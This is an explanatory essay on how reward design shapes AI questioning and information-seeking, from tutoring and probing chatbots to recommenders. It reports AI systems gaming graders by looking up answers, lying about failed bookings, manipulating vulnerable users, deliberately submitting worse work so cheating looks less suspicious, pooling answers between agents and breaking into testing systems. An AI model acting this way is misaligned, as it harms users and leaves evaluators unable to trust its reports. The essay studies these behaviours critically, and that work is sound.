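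Badly chosen extra rewards can distort a system's behaviour. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated cyclist that earned a reward for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on each lap without reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every situation a score, called its *potential*, and the bonus for each step is the change in potential. If the cyclist's potential is closeness to the goal, riding towards it earns a bonus, riding back loses the same amount, and riding in a full circle earns nothing overall.

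In Wan and colleagues' version, the potential is the classifier's accuracy. If we ignore discounting, the bonuses over a conversation of N turns add up to:

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_N − p_{N−1}) = p_N − p₀

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the starting accuracy, p₀, and the final accuracy, p_N. The starting accuracy is the same whatever the tutor does, so it can't affect which policy is best, but the final accuracy depends on what the tutor asks.

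The theorem holds for a conversation that never ends, because discounting shrinks this final term to nothing, but the term remains if the conversation ends. Wan and colleagues take the theorem from a paper by Adam Eck and others, who pointed out this restriction in a later paper, according to Forbes and colleagues.

Suppose a lesson is worth 5 points under the original reward, and spending a turn asking about the pupil's preference lowers this to 4 because the answer won't change the lesson. The tutor shouldn't ask. But if asking raises the classifier's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9, and the curiosity reward has a weight of 9, as in Wan and colleagues' experiment, the tutor gains a bonus of 3.6. Asking is now worth 7.6 points, so it becomes the best policy.

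Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed correcting this by setting the potential to zero at the end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. If we measure potential as p − ½, the correction deducts 3.6 points at the end of the lesson. Asking is then worth 4 points again, and the tutor scores higher by not asking. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) still gives this as the only condition on the potential in tasks that end.

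The training rewards that Wan and colleagues list include no such deduction, so their tutors earned a lasting reward for knowing the pupil's preference. This may partly explain why their method worked. The original reward took no account of pupils' preferences, so a tutor following the best policy under that reward would have had little reason to adapt to them. The bonus might also have helped because training rarely finds the best policy, and a bonus can change which policy training finds even when it doesn't change which policy is best.

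With the correction, a tutor would gain from asking a question only if the answer improved the lesson according to the original reward. Designers want this when the original reward is a good measure of what pupils need. But the correction also preserves bad objectives. If the original reward were minutes of use, the policy that maximises minutes would still score highest after a perfectly corrected curiosity bonus was added.

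### When the operator chooses the question

In *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service chatbot to collect a specific piece of information for its operator. In their example, a customer asks a commodity exchange's chatbot about the price of iron ore. The chatbot answers, then asks whether the customer has been following inventory levels, because the exchange could use the reply to improve its pricing models.

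At each turn, a small language model decides whether to probe for the information or wait, and a larger one writes the message. The small model learned from these rewards:

| Decision | Circumstances | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The user provides the information | +2.0 |
| Probe | The user refuses or is annoyed | −1.0 |
| Probe | The probe gets no useful reply, but no refusal | −0.2 |
| Wait | The user has just refused | +1.5 |
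| Wait | The last probe got no useful reply | +0.3 |
| Wait | The chatbot also waited last time | −2.0 |

No reward depends on whether the chatbot answered the customer's own question. A chatbot can also score higher by annoying the customer first, because the reward for backing off is larger than the penalty for provoking a refusal. A chatbot that gets the information immediately earns 2 points. One that provokes a refusal, waits a turn and then gets the information earns −1 + 1.5 + 2 = 2.5 points, or about 2.4 after the small discount the researchers applied to later rewards.

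When GPT-4o mini wrote the messages, reinforcement learning made refusals more common, though Huang and colleagues don't report that the chatbot sought them on purpose. Before reinforcement learning, the small model had learned only from examples of good and bad moments to probe, and customers rejected or ignored 8% of probes on one set of financial questions and 21% on another. Afterward, they rejected or ignored 14% and 35%. The chatbot also got the information more often, with success rates rising from 88% to 93% on the first set and from 65% to 81% on the second.

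Tests on 1,200 simulated customers compared the finished system with chatbots that had only been told to probe. With GPT-4o mini, the system got the information in 87.4% of conversations, while the best alternative got it in 85.8%. Customers' responses differed more. They rejected or ignored 24.6% of the system's probes, compared with 50.3% of the alternative's. With a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, the success rates were 74.1% and 61.3%, and the rejection rates 36.7% and 60.2%.

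Huang and colleagues also report that user satisfaction was 23.73% higher on average. However, they didn't ask anyone how satisfied they were. They calculated satisfaction on a five-point scale from how naturally the probes fitted into the conversation and what share of them the customer accepted:

satisfaction = (coherence of the probes + 5 × share of probes accepted) / 2

The formula rates a customer who hands over the information as more satisfied than one who declines, regardless of what they got in return. It also leaves out whether the chatbot answered the customer's questions. When the researchers used GPT-5.2 to write the messages, the chatbot had a higher satisfaction score than the two alternatives, even though it answered only 76% of customers' questions and they answered 92% and almost 100%.

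The chatbot's conversations were 39.5% shorter than those of the best alternative, but the researchers ended each conversation as soon as the chatbot had the information it was seeking. A chatbot with no instructions to probe averaged 7.6 of a possible 8 turns because it never got that information. The shorter conversations show that the chatbot got its information sooner, but they are little evidence that customers got their answers sooner.

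Six people also played customers. They could choose whether to answer, and the trained chatbot did best with them too. But they had only five conversations with each chatbot, about questions the researchers had given them, and they had also scored some of the simulated conversations.

The chatbot asks questions whose answers benefit only the operator. Its curiosity doesn't serve engagement, because it has an incentive to keep conversations short. In one sample conversation, a simulated customer declines to give some figures on commercial mortgages. The chatbot answers the customer's next two questions, then asks for the figures again and gets them. A real customer might find this polite and might not realise that the figures had nothing to do with the help they received.

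Huang and colleagues strongly condemn using such chatbots to collect private data or sensitive corporate information. The protection against this in their training was that some simulated customers had instructions to refuse private questions. If a customer answers, the chatbot gets the same reward whether the information is harmless or confidential.

### Learning which users to exploit

A chatbot can also learn about its users without asking them anything. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some would approve if it encouraged them, while the rest preferred sound advice.

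Each user had a written background. The vulnerable users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this from other differences in the backgrounds, without being told that these users were gullible.

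Vulnerable users can have a large influence on training even if they make up only 2% of users. Suppose that sound advice earns 0.9 points from most users but only 0.2 from vulnerable ones, who give 0.9 for encouragement. A chatbot that learns to treat the two groups differently raises its average score only from 0.886 to 0.9. But whenever it recognises a vulnerable user, encouragement earns it 0.7 points more than sound advice, however rare such users are. The training only has to include enough of them for the chatbot to learn the pattern.

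The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, so the chatbot couldn't ask questions and use the answers. The experiment shows that training can teach a chatbot to use personal details against a user once it has them. A chatbot in a longer conversation would have a reason to ask for those details, but Williams and colleagues didn't test this. They tried training over as many as ten steps and found it too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

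In another of their settings, the chatbot does ask questions. A user asks it to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. Users can't see the failure and tend to give poor ratings if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to discourage the user from travelling. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened and asked the user for more information. These questions postponed an admission that would have lowered its rating, though they could look diligent in a transcript.

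The researchers tried to prevent such behaviour by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this could stop the chatbot from lying about having made a booking. But it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change in the chatbots. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy chatbot scored about the same on these tests as it had before training. To detect the change, an operator would have needed to test the chatbot with the kinds of users it had learned to exploit.

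### What simulated users can and can't stand in for

Wan and colleagues' tutors all taught the same kinds of pupil, with the same classifier monitoring them, so the differences between the tutors must come mostly from their rewards. Researchers couldn't isolate the cause as well on a real tutoring service, where pupils come and go and the company changes other things at the same time. A simulation also lets researchers study harm without causing it. Williams and colleagues note that repeatedly deploying their chatbots to real people could have been unethical and expensive.

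Simulated users tend to be unusually cooperative. Wan and colleagues' pupils sound delighted in every sample lesson, including the one where the tutor ignores what the pupil wants. A real child might complain, stop paying attention or go along with it, and we can't learn from the simulation how often each would happen. Huang and colleagues told their simulated customers never to say that they didn't know the answer and to include a question in every reply, so these customers always have something to tell the chatbot and never leave.

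The simulated user, the chatbot and the judge are often all language models, and they may share biases that people don't have. A chatbot might learn to ask questions that simulated users respond to more favorably than people would. Adding more simulated users wouldn't correct this, because they would all have the same bias.

As with the simulated recommenders, how often this happens outside the laboratory depends on how real people behave. Williams and colleagues need to assume only that a small minority would approve of harmful encouragement. Huang and colleagues' claim that customers will be satisfied depends much more on real customers' behavior.

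### Rewarding questions for their results

A designer can also reward a question based on how the conversation turns out for the user. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) did this by simulating the next few turns after each reply, with a language model playing the user. The chatbot's reward depended on whether the conversation achieved the user's goal, such as working code or a document close to the one the user had in mind.

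In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies the code immediately but makes several unwarranted assumptions, while another first asks what the user needs. A judge that scored only the immediate reply rated the code higher. When the researchers simulated the next two or three turns, the reply with the questions scored much higher, because the user's answers led to code that worked. This supports the idea that chatbots learn to ask too few questions when people rate each reply on its own.

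The reward also included a penalty of up to 1 point for length and a bonus of up to 1 point for how engaging or interactive another language model judged the conversation to be. The bonus could therefore fully offset the length penalty. The trained chatbots still used fewer words than the original model. But on the document task, one version's interactivity score doubled from 46 to 92 out of 100, while its similarity to the intended document rose only from 32.2 to 36.8.

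Unlike most of these experiments, Wu and colleagues' included a fairly large test with real people, in which 201 online workers wrote a document with a chatbot. Those who used the trained chatbot were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model, and spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than those who used a version that was simply instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. This is better evidence of benefit than a simulated user's approval. But the workers were paid for each conversation and had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether they would have chosen to answer so many questions.

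The trained chatbot didn't always ask for clarification at the right times. On a separate test, it did so for 53% of ambiguous questions but also for 28% of clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the original model. One person in the writing study complained that the chatbot had asked for information they had already given.

Later work has made this kind of training more selective. *InfoPO* rewards the agent both for how much a reply changes its next action and for the final outcome. The balance between the two depends on how clearly the outcome rewards distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

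Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed some details, so they knew what was missing. They rewarded a model for questions that recovered the missing details and for questions that led to a more complete final answer, and penalized it for long conversations.

Before training, the model responded with a question to only about 2% of the vague requests. Afterwards, it did so for about 88% of those that left the user's goal unclear and 91% of those that also lacked other details. It asked questions on only 5% of complete requests, compared with about 43% for the original model when instructed to ask questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user always revealed a missing detail when the model asked for it, so real users would probably benefit less.

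This method is technically similar to Huang and colleagues'. Both reward a chatbot for obtaining items on a list whose answers it can't see, and discourage it from wasting turns. But Zhang and colleagues' list is meant to serve the user and contains what they left out of their request, while Huang and colleagues' contains what the operator wants to know. An operator could use either method with the other's list.

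Zhang and colleagues warn that somebody could adapt their method to collect personal information that a task doesn't need. Their own reward gives credit only for details required for the final answer. They recommend that companies limit what a chatbot may ask for, check its questions about sensitive subjects, and give users a clear way to decline.

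## Tests of AI agents: searching for the grader's answer instead of solving the task

When an AI agent writes code or solves puzzles, a program called a grader usually scores its work. The grader may run tests on the agent's code or compare the agent's answer with a stored one. An agent rewarded for its score has a reason to find out about the grader, much as a chatbot rewarded for what it learns about its users has a reason to question them.

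### What an answer key is worth

Suppose an agent has to write a program that calculates postage. It earns 1 point if the program gives the right price for five test parcels, and nothing otherwise. If it relies on what it already knows, it has a 30% chance of passing. Reading the post office's price list would raise this to only 80%, since it could still make mistakes in the code. But if it found the file containing the five test parcels and their prices, it could write a program that returns those prices and be certain to pass. The value of information is therefore 0.5 points for the price list and 0.7 for the test file.

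Once the agent has the test file, it no longer needs the price list, so it has no reason to learn how postage works. But anyone who wants to post a sixth parcel would much rather the agent had read the price list.

The agent has to find the test file first. If it has a 50% chance of finding it, looking for the file is worth 0.35 points, less than reading the price list. But suppose the price list is so confusing that reading it raises the chance of passing only to 40%. Reading it is then worth 0.1 points, and looking for the test file becomes the better choice. If nothing penalises the search, we should expect agents to look for answers more often when a task is hard, and most often when it's impossible.

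*Reward hacking* is when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Some reward hacks need no special information, but others start with a search. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a coding agent that, while working on a request from an open-source project, searched for the request's title on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Such a search can turn up the solution the project's programmers wrote.

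A human programmer might well run the same search, and it would be harmless on a new problem because nobody would have published a solution yet. But many coding tests reuse old problems, so the search can turn up the solution the agent is supposed to produce.

### Agents that looked for the answers

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its records of earlier tests for cases where a model looked for the answer instead of solving the task. It used a language model to read the transcripts, and people checked each successful case. One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions. Solving a puzzle means finding a hidden string called a flag, and competitors have published solutions to many of the puzzles. GPT-5 successfully used a published solution in three runs, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in one.

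In another test, SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix old bugs in real software. CAISI had given the agents internet access so they could install the programs they needed. In 2 of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to read a later version of the code, in which somebody had already fixed the bug. In one transcript, o3 wrote that it was downloading the code for "a lesson".

Hamin and Edelman, who introduced CAISI's findings, report that agents successfully looked up answers in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Another kind of cheating, which didn't require finding answers, was more common. On a test that asked agents to exploit a particular software flaw, 4.8% of runs succeeded by crashing the server in some other way.

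More recent tests have found much higher rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 of the Cybench puzzles, with no rule against looking up answers. The models tried to find the answer online or in the testing system in 33% of runs, and 21 of the 22 did so at least once. To identify these attempts, a language model read every transcript, a program scanned for suspicious commands, and a person settled the cases where the two still disagreed.

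CAISI's 0.3% covers only runs that succeeded because of a look-up, while Kouremetis and colleagues also counted failed attempts, including searches that named the competition but found nothing useful. They also gave their models dedicated web search tools. If we count only runs in which the model passed after trying to cheat, their rate is still about 15%, although in some of those runs the model may have solved the puzzle without using what it found.

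Rates of reward hacking also vary greatly between tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks but in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes similar conduct in the institute's own hacking tests, which did have rules. All five models tested tried to break the rules at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the testing software to see whether it would reveal them.

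One of these tests was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept looking for another way to succeed, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert, but no information leaked. The model's persistence fits the prediction about impossible tasks, though it's only one case.

Agents can also run experiments on a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. The model submitted work partly to learn what the grader would check, which is a clear example of directed information-seeking.

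Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos model. The model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An evaluator who saw only the score could easily have missed the cheating.

Agents may also get answers from each other. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that in June 2026, OpenAI agents working on a web look-up task used a German wiki to ask one another for answers and pool their results. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

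### Cheating, or a sensible reading of the instructions?

An agent with a web search tool, a puzzle to solve and no rule against looking up the answer could reasonably conclude that looking it up is allowed. Evaluators often call this cheating anyway. CAISI defines cheating by whether a solution defeats the purpose of the test, and doesn't try to judge whether the model understood that purpose. Under the judging instructions in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), any agent that retrieves a published answer fails, even if it also did real work. These definitions make sense for deciding whether a score is valid, but they don't explain why the agent searched for the answer.

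Kouremetis and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by running every model under three conditions. In the first, they gave no rule about cheating. In the second, they told the models to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution online or in the testing system. In the third, they listed the forbidden actions in detail and warned that a flag obtained through any of them would count as a failure.

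| | No rule | Plain rule | Detailed rule and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | **8.5%** |
| Runs with a web search for the answer | 161 | 76 | **25** |
| Runs with probing of the testing system | **15** | 29 | 20 |
| Puzzles solved without any attempt to cheat | 26.1% | **36.0%** | 34.4% |
| Cases of mentioning the rule, then breaking it | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The plain rule cut the rate of attempts by almost half without threatening any loss of score, which suggests that much of the searching in the first condition happened because nobody had told the models not to do it. The further fall in the third condition is harder to interpret because the warning made a copied flag worthless if anyone noticed. A model that aimed only to maximize its score would also have had less reason to look for one.

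Models that looked up answers didn't always need them. With no rule, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, but it attempted to cheat in all but 8 of those runs. Under the plain rule, it passed 20 without attempting to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's results can vary by about four puzzles between runs by chance, which is far too little to explain the rise from 8 to 20 passes without attempts to cheat. A web search takes little effort, so an agent may find it worthwhile even when it could probably solve the puzzle itself.

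Both rules forbade probing the testing system, but neither reduced it. Seven models that hadn't probed the system in the first condition did so in the third. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the rules may have redirected some of the cheating instead of stopping it. But each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, and the numbers are small. Much of the increase under the plain rule came from Google's two models, which went from 2 runs with probing to 12.

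Misunderstanding can't explain the seven cases in which a model mentioned the detailed rule and then broke it. AISI likewise saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then take it. When AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed. AISI accepts that some models may have misunderstood the rules. It also warns that models often don't mention cheating in their reasoning even when they cheat, so not mentioning it is weak evidence of an honest mistake.

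Evaluators can also block access to the answers. CAISI reports that when the company Scale AI blocked models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. That figure presumably applies only to questions whose answers the models had been looking up, because Kouremetis and colleagues cite Scale AI's study as finding that models looked up answers to only about 3% of questions.

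### Does training teach agents to look for the grader?

Companies rarely publish the rewards they use in training, and evaluators usually see only the finished model. Evaluators can count how often it searches for the grader's answer, but they have to infer whether training rewarded this. AISI found no consistent relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, so it thinks training methods matter a great deal. Kouremetis and colleagues found no clear relationship either. But CAISI cites an earlier study in which more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible tasks.

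Newer training may have reduced the problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

The most direct evidence about training comes from copies of o3 that OpenAI saved during a stretch of reinforcement learning, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. OpenAI reported in a March 2026 post that as this training went on, the model mentioned reward more often in its written reasoning and more often searched its surroundings for a grader that it assumed was there.

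Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research compared an early copy with a late one on tests designed to bring out this behaviour. The copies searched for things like grading scripts and answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of runs, and the late copy did so more often. The count includes runs in which the model came across the grader while exploring for the task and then read it, so it doesn't show that the copies meant to cheat. Two other signs of pursuing the grader's approval, in the model's reasoning and in its final actions, were no more common in the late copy on these tests.

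OpenAI also reports very little successful reward hacking during this stretch of training. If that is right, training can't often have rewarded the model for cheating, and something else must explain why it searched more. The searching may have increased because reading the tests also helps an agent that writes honest code. Tests show what a program is supposed to do, and good programmers read them for that reason. Training could then reward the search even when the model doesn't misuse what it finds, and the model might keep searching where the grader is off limits.

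OpenAI found that the task's incentives matter too. In one test, the model read that scoring above a threshold on a quiz would block its deployment. As training went on, it reasoned more about being evaluated. This increase didn't occur when the researchers changed the text to say that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. A general habit of thinking about tests can't explain this difference. But the comparison measured what the model reasoned about, not what it searched for.

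Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its reward by training copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task.

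| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | **87%** | **9%** |

The late copy's behaviour depended much more than the early copy's on what it believed the grader wanted. Facts about the grader would have changed the late copy's choice in most cases, but the early copy's in relatively few. The late copy therefore had more to gain from finding out how its work would be scored.

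The researchers also compared ordinary models with versions rewarded for hacking during training. They gave the models invented documents about which of two coding styles the grader preferred, and measured how far the models' style shifted towards that preference. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the shift was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the version rewarded for hacking. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points, respectively.

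Neither experiment counted how often the models looked for the grader. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, hide the answers from only one copy during training, and then give both a new task with an answer key they could find. If the copy that could find answers during training searched for the key more often, the difference in training would be the likely cause.

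## Field data: products built to maximise engagement

Some companies publish the targets they optimise their products for. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that recommends Pins, the image posts on Pinterest. Ideally, the system would optimise for whether the user comes back within a set time. It can't observe that when it picks a Pin, so it relies on forecasts of whether the user will open the Pin and what they will do next. The reward is zero if the user doesn't open the Pin and so never enters what the paper calls a "rabbit hole".

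When we know a product's objective, we can look at what it leads the system, or the company, to find out.

### How a live recommender explores

A news site has to choose which article to put at the top of its page. New articles keep arriving, and the site can learn how popular each one is only by showing it to readers. One common rule gives every article a score:

score = clicks / n + c × √(ln t / n)

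Here n is the number of times the site has shown the article, t is the total for all articles, and the designer sets c. The first part is the estimated click rate, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the site shows the article more often. The score is called an *upper confidence bound* because it is roughly the highest click rate the article could plausibly have. The site shows the article with the highest score.

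Suppose that c is 0.2 and the site has two articles:

| Article | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 900 | 90 | 10% | 1.8% | 11.8% |
| How to recognise a stroke | 100 | 8 | 8% | 5.3% | **13.3%** |

The site shows the stroke article, even though readers have clicked on it less often. If the article's click rate stays at 8%, its score falls below the gossip's after about 100 more showings, and the site goes back to the gossip.

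By then the site has a better estimate of how often people click on the stroke article, but no more evidence about whether it helped anyone to recognise a stroke, because a reader who learns something important and a reader who taps the headline by accident each add one click. The rule resolves uncertainty only about click rates. It treats those rates as fixed, so it explores to learn about readers and not to change them, unlike the simulated recommender that polarised its users.

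In 2010, Lihong Li and colleagues adapted this rule to individual readers of Yahoo's front page. Their version predicts clicks from features of the reader and the article, so one person's click also reduces uncertainty about what similar readers will click. They tested it on a log of more than 33 million events in which Yahoo had picked articles at random, and counted only the cases where their algorithm would have made the same pick. It got 12.5% more clicks than a version that ignored differences between readers.

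### Exploring for the long term

A recommender that never explores tends to narrow what people see, because it learns only from the items it shows, and those are the items it already predicts people will like. But exploring often lowers engagement at first, so a company needs some evidence that it helps later. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for that evidence on one of the largest short-video platforms, which serves billions of users.

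An ordinary A/B test gives one random group of users the new system and another the old one, then compares the groups. Su and colleagues point out that this misses much of the benefit of exploration. If the new system discovers a good video by a little-known creator, the old system can recommend it too, and the difference between the groups disappears. They therefore divided the videos as well as the users. For example, a system that explores might recommend videos from one 5% of the collection to 5% of users, while a system that doesn't deliberately explore recommends videos from a separate 5% to another 5% of users.

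The exploring system reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. After a set number of positive interactions, a video had to compete without this help. Compared with the other group, 119% more videos went on to get more than 100 further positive interactions within a week. For thresholds between 10,000 and 10 million over three months, the increase was about 50%.

Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos by hiding a random share of them from some users for four weeks. The number of "satisfied daily active users" fell, and the loss grew over time. This doesn't prove that adding videos would help as much as removing them hurts, and the researchers expect the benefit of adding more to level off at some point.

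Another experiment tested a more selective way to explore, which uses Thompson sampling to rank videos by the chance that the user will finish them. Over six weeks, users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the video's age. The number of satisfied daily users also increased.

This is good evidence that exploration can widen what people see and enjoy. The system, however, explored to learn whether people would finish videos. The evidence of benefit comes from a different measure, which the company based on satisfaction surveys. This measure is also a proxy, because a model predicts the survey answers for most interactions. It also rises when more people use the platform.

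### The company explores too

A company that runs an A/B test is also seeking information, so we can value the test the same way as a chatbot's question. Suppose a company thinks a new version of its app is equally likely to raise weekly use by 4% or lower it by 4%. Releasing the new version untested would gain the company nothing on average, but a test lets it release the version only if use goes up, for an average gain of 2%. A test of whether the new version makes users sleep less would be worth nothing to this company, unless tired users spent more or less time on the app.

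*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large programme of this kind at Meta, which runs chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engages at all, and depth is the total engagement of those who do. The paper compares the work to climbing a mountain in unknown terrain. At each step, the team collects conversations to estimate the "local engagingness", trains reward models to estimate it elsewhere, and then adjusts the chatbot to be more engaging.

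The main reward model learned from paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Other models learned from users' behaviour, and one predicted whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. The team used that prediction to help select replies for training. They tested each new chatbot for a week, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one. Seven of the eight versions they released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

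The eighth reduced depth by 2.9%, although a reward model had rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. The chatbot had become better at getting high ratings from the reward model than at engaging people. The team now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning.

A model of what engages people also goes out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply in 61% of live-chat comparisons from that month's batch, but in only 50% to 51% of those from the next three batches, about as good as guessing. A company that aims to maximise engagement therefore has a reason to keep collecting information about what engages people for as long as it runs the product.

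### Does more use mean more benefit?

Defenders of engagement metrics usually argue that people spend time on things they value. This is often true, and critics have sometimes blamed algorithms for users' own choices. For example, studies found that viewers often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites, after many people had blamed YouTube's recommendations.

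In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried to separate what users choose from what the algorithm adds. They studied Twitter, whose algorithm at the time ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing them on Twitter first.

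The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. When the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm had selected. Earlier experiments by Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So for political tweets, at least, more time on the site is poor evidence that people are seeing what they want.

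The researchers also built a third timeline from the tweets that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have contained more tweets that people already agreed with, which would be a drawback of asking users what they want. The audit can't show which tweets, if any, Twitter selected to learn about its users.

In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, a session can lengthen because the reflective self has more to gain (a higher q) or because the impulsive self finds it harder to stop (a higher p). The average session lasts:

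1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term counts the items the user gains from, and the second counts the items after that. Suppose that each item of the first kind is worth 1 point to the user and each item of the second kind costs 1 point in lost time. An operator could then lengthen sessions in two ways:

| | q | p | Items worth seeing | Items after that | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
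| Original app | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More worth seeing | 0.89 | 0.50 | 9 | 1 | **10** | **8** |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | **10** | **0** |

An A/B test of session length would give both changes the same score, so the operator needs other data to tell them apart. If the reflective self decides whether to open the app, people should return more often after the first change and less often after the second. Return visits are imperfect evidence, though, because a notification can also bring the impulsive self back. The operator could also ask people about individual items, as Milli and colleagues did, or turn off autoplay for a random group of users. If their sessions became much shorter and they didn't miss the longer ones, p was probably high.

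### XiaoIce: learning what keeps people talking

Microsoft launched the companion chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014, and by 2018 it had attracted 660 million users. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) explain that they optimised it for the expected number of conversation turns per session. The average rose from 5 turns in the first generation to 23 in the fourth, and stayed there. In their user study, conversations between people averaged 9 turns.

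We can't tell from this rise which changes kept people talking, because Microsoft added voice, images, new skills and new countries along the way. The A/B tests are more informative. A component that controls when the conversation changes subject, and to what, added half a turn to the average conversation in a month-long test. The ability to comment on pictures doubled the number of turns in conversations that included them.

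XiaoIce's subject-changing component looks for signs of boredom, such as "OK" or "I see". In one sample conversation, after a user says "Boring" and mentions going to bed, XiaoIce mentions liking a singer and offers to send one of the singer's songs, which the user eventually saves as a favourite. Zhou and colleagues explain that XiaoIce tries a new topic partly to learn the user's preferences, which "would lead to more engagement in the future". This clearly describes curiosity that serves engagement, although this user seems to have enjoyed the result.

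The objective also affected which replies counted as good. The team trained XiaoIce on replies labelled 0 if they were likely to end the conversation, 1 if they would keep it going, and 2 if they would drive it forward. When a user says their stomach hurts, asking whether they have been drinking hot water gets a 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" gets a 2.

Zhou and colleagues knew that asking more questions could inflate their metric. A chatbot that keeps replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen the current conversation, but people then stop coming back. They therefore averaged the number of turns over one to six months. They also added skills such as checking the weather, which shorten conversations at first but make the chatbot more useful. A long-term engagement metric rules out some of the worst questions, but it doesn't rule out keeping people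 up late. The longest typed conversation the team recorded lasted more than 29 hours. To protect users' health, they limited sessions to 30 minutes so that people would have to take breaks, which maximising the metric alone would not have led them to do.

They don't report how often XiaoIce asked questions.

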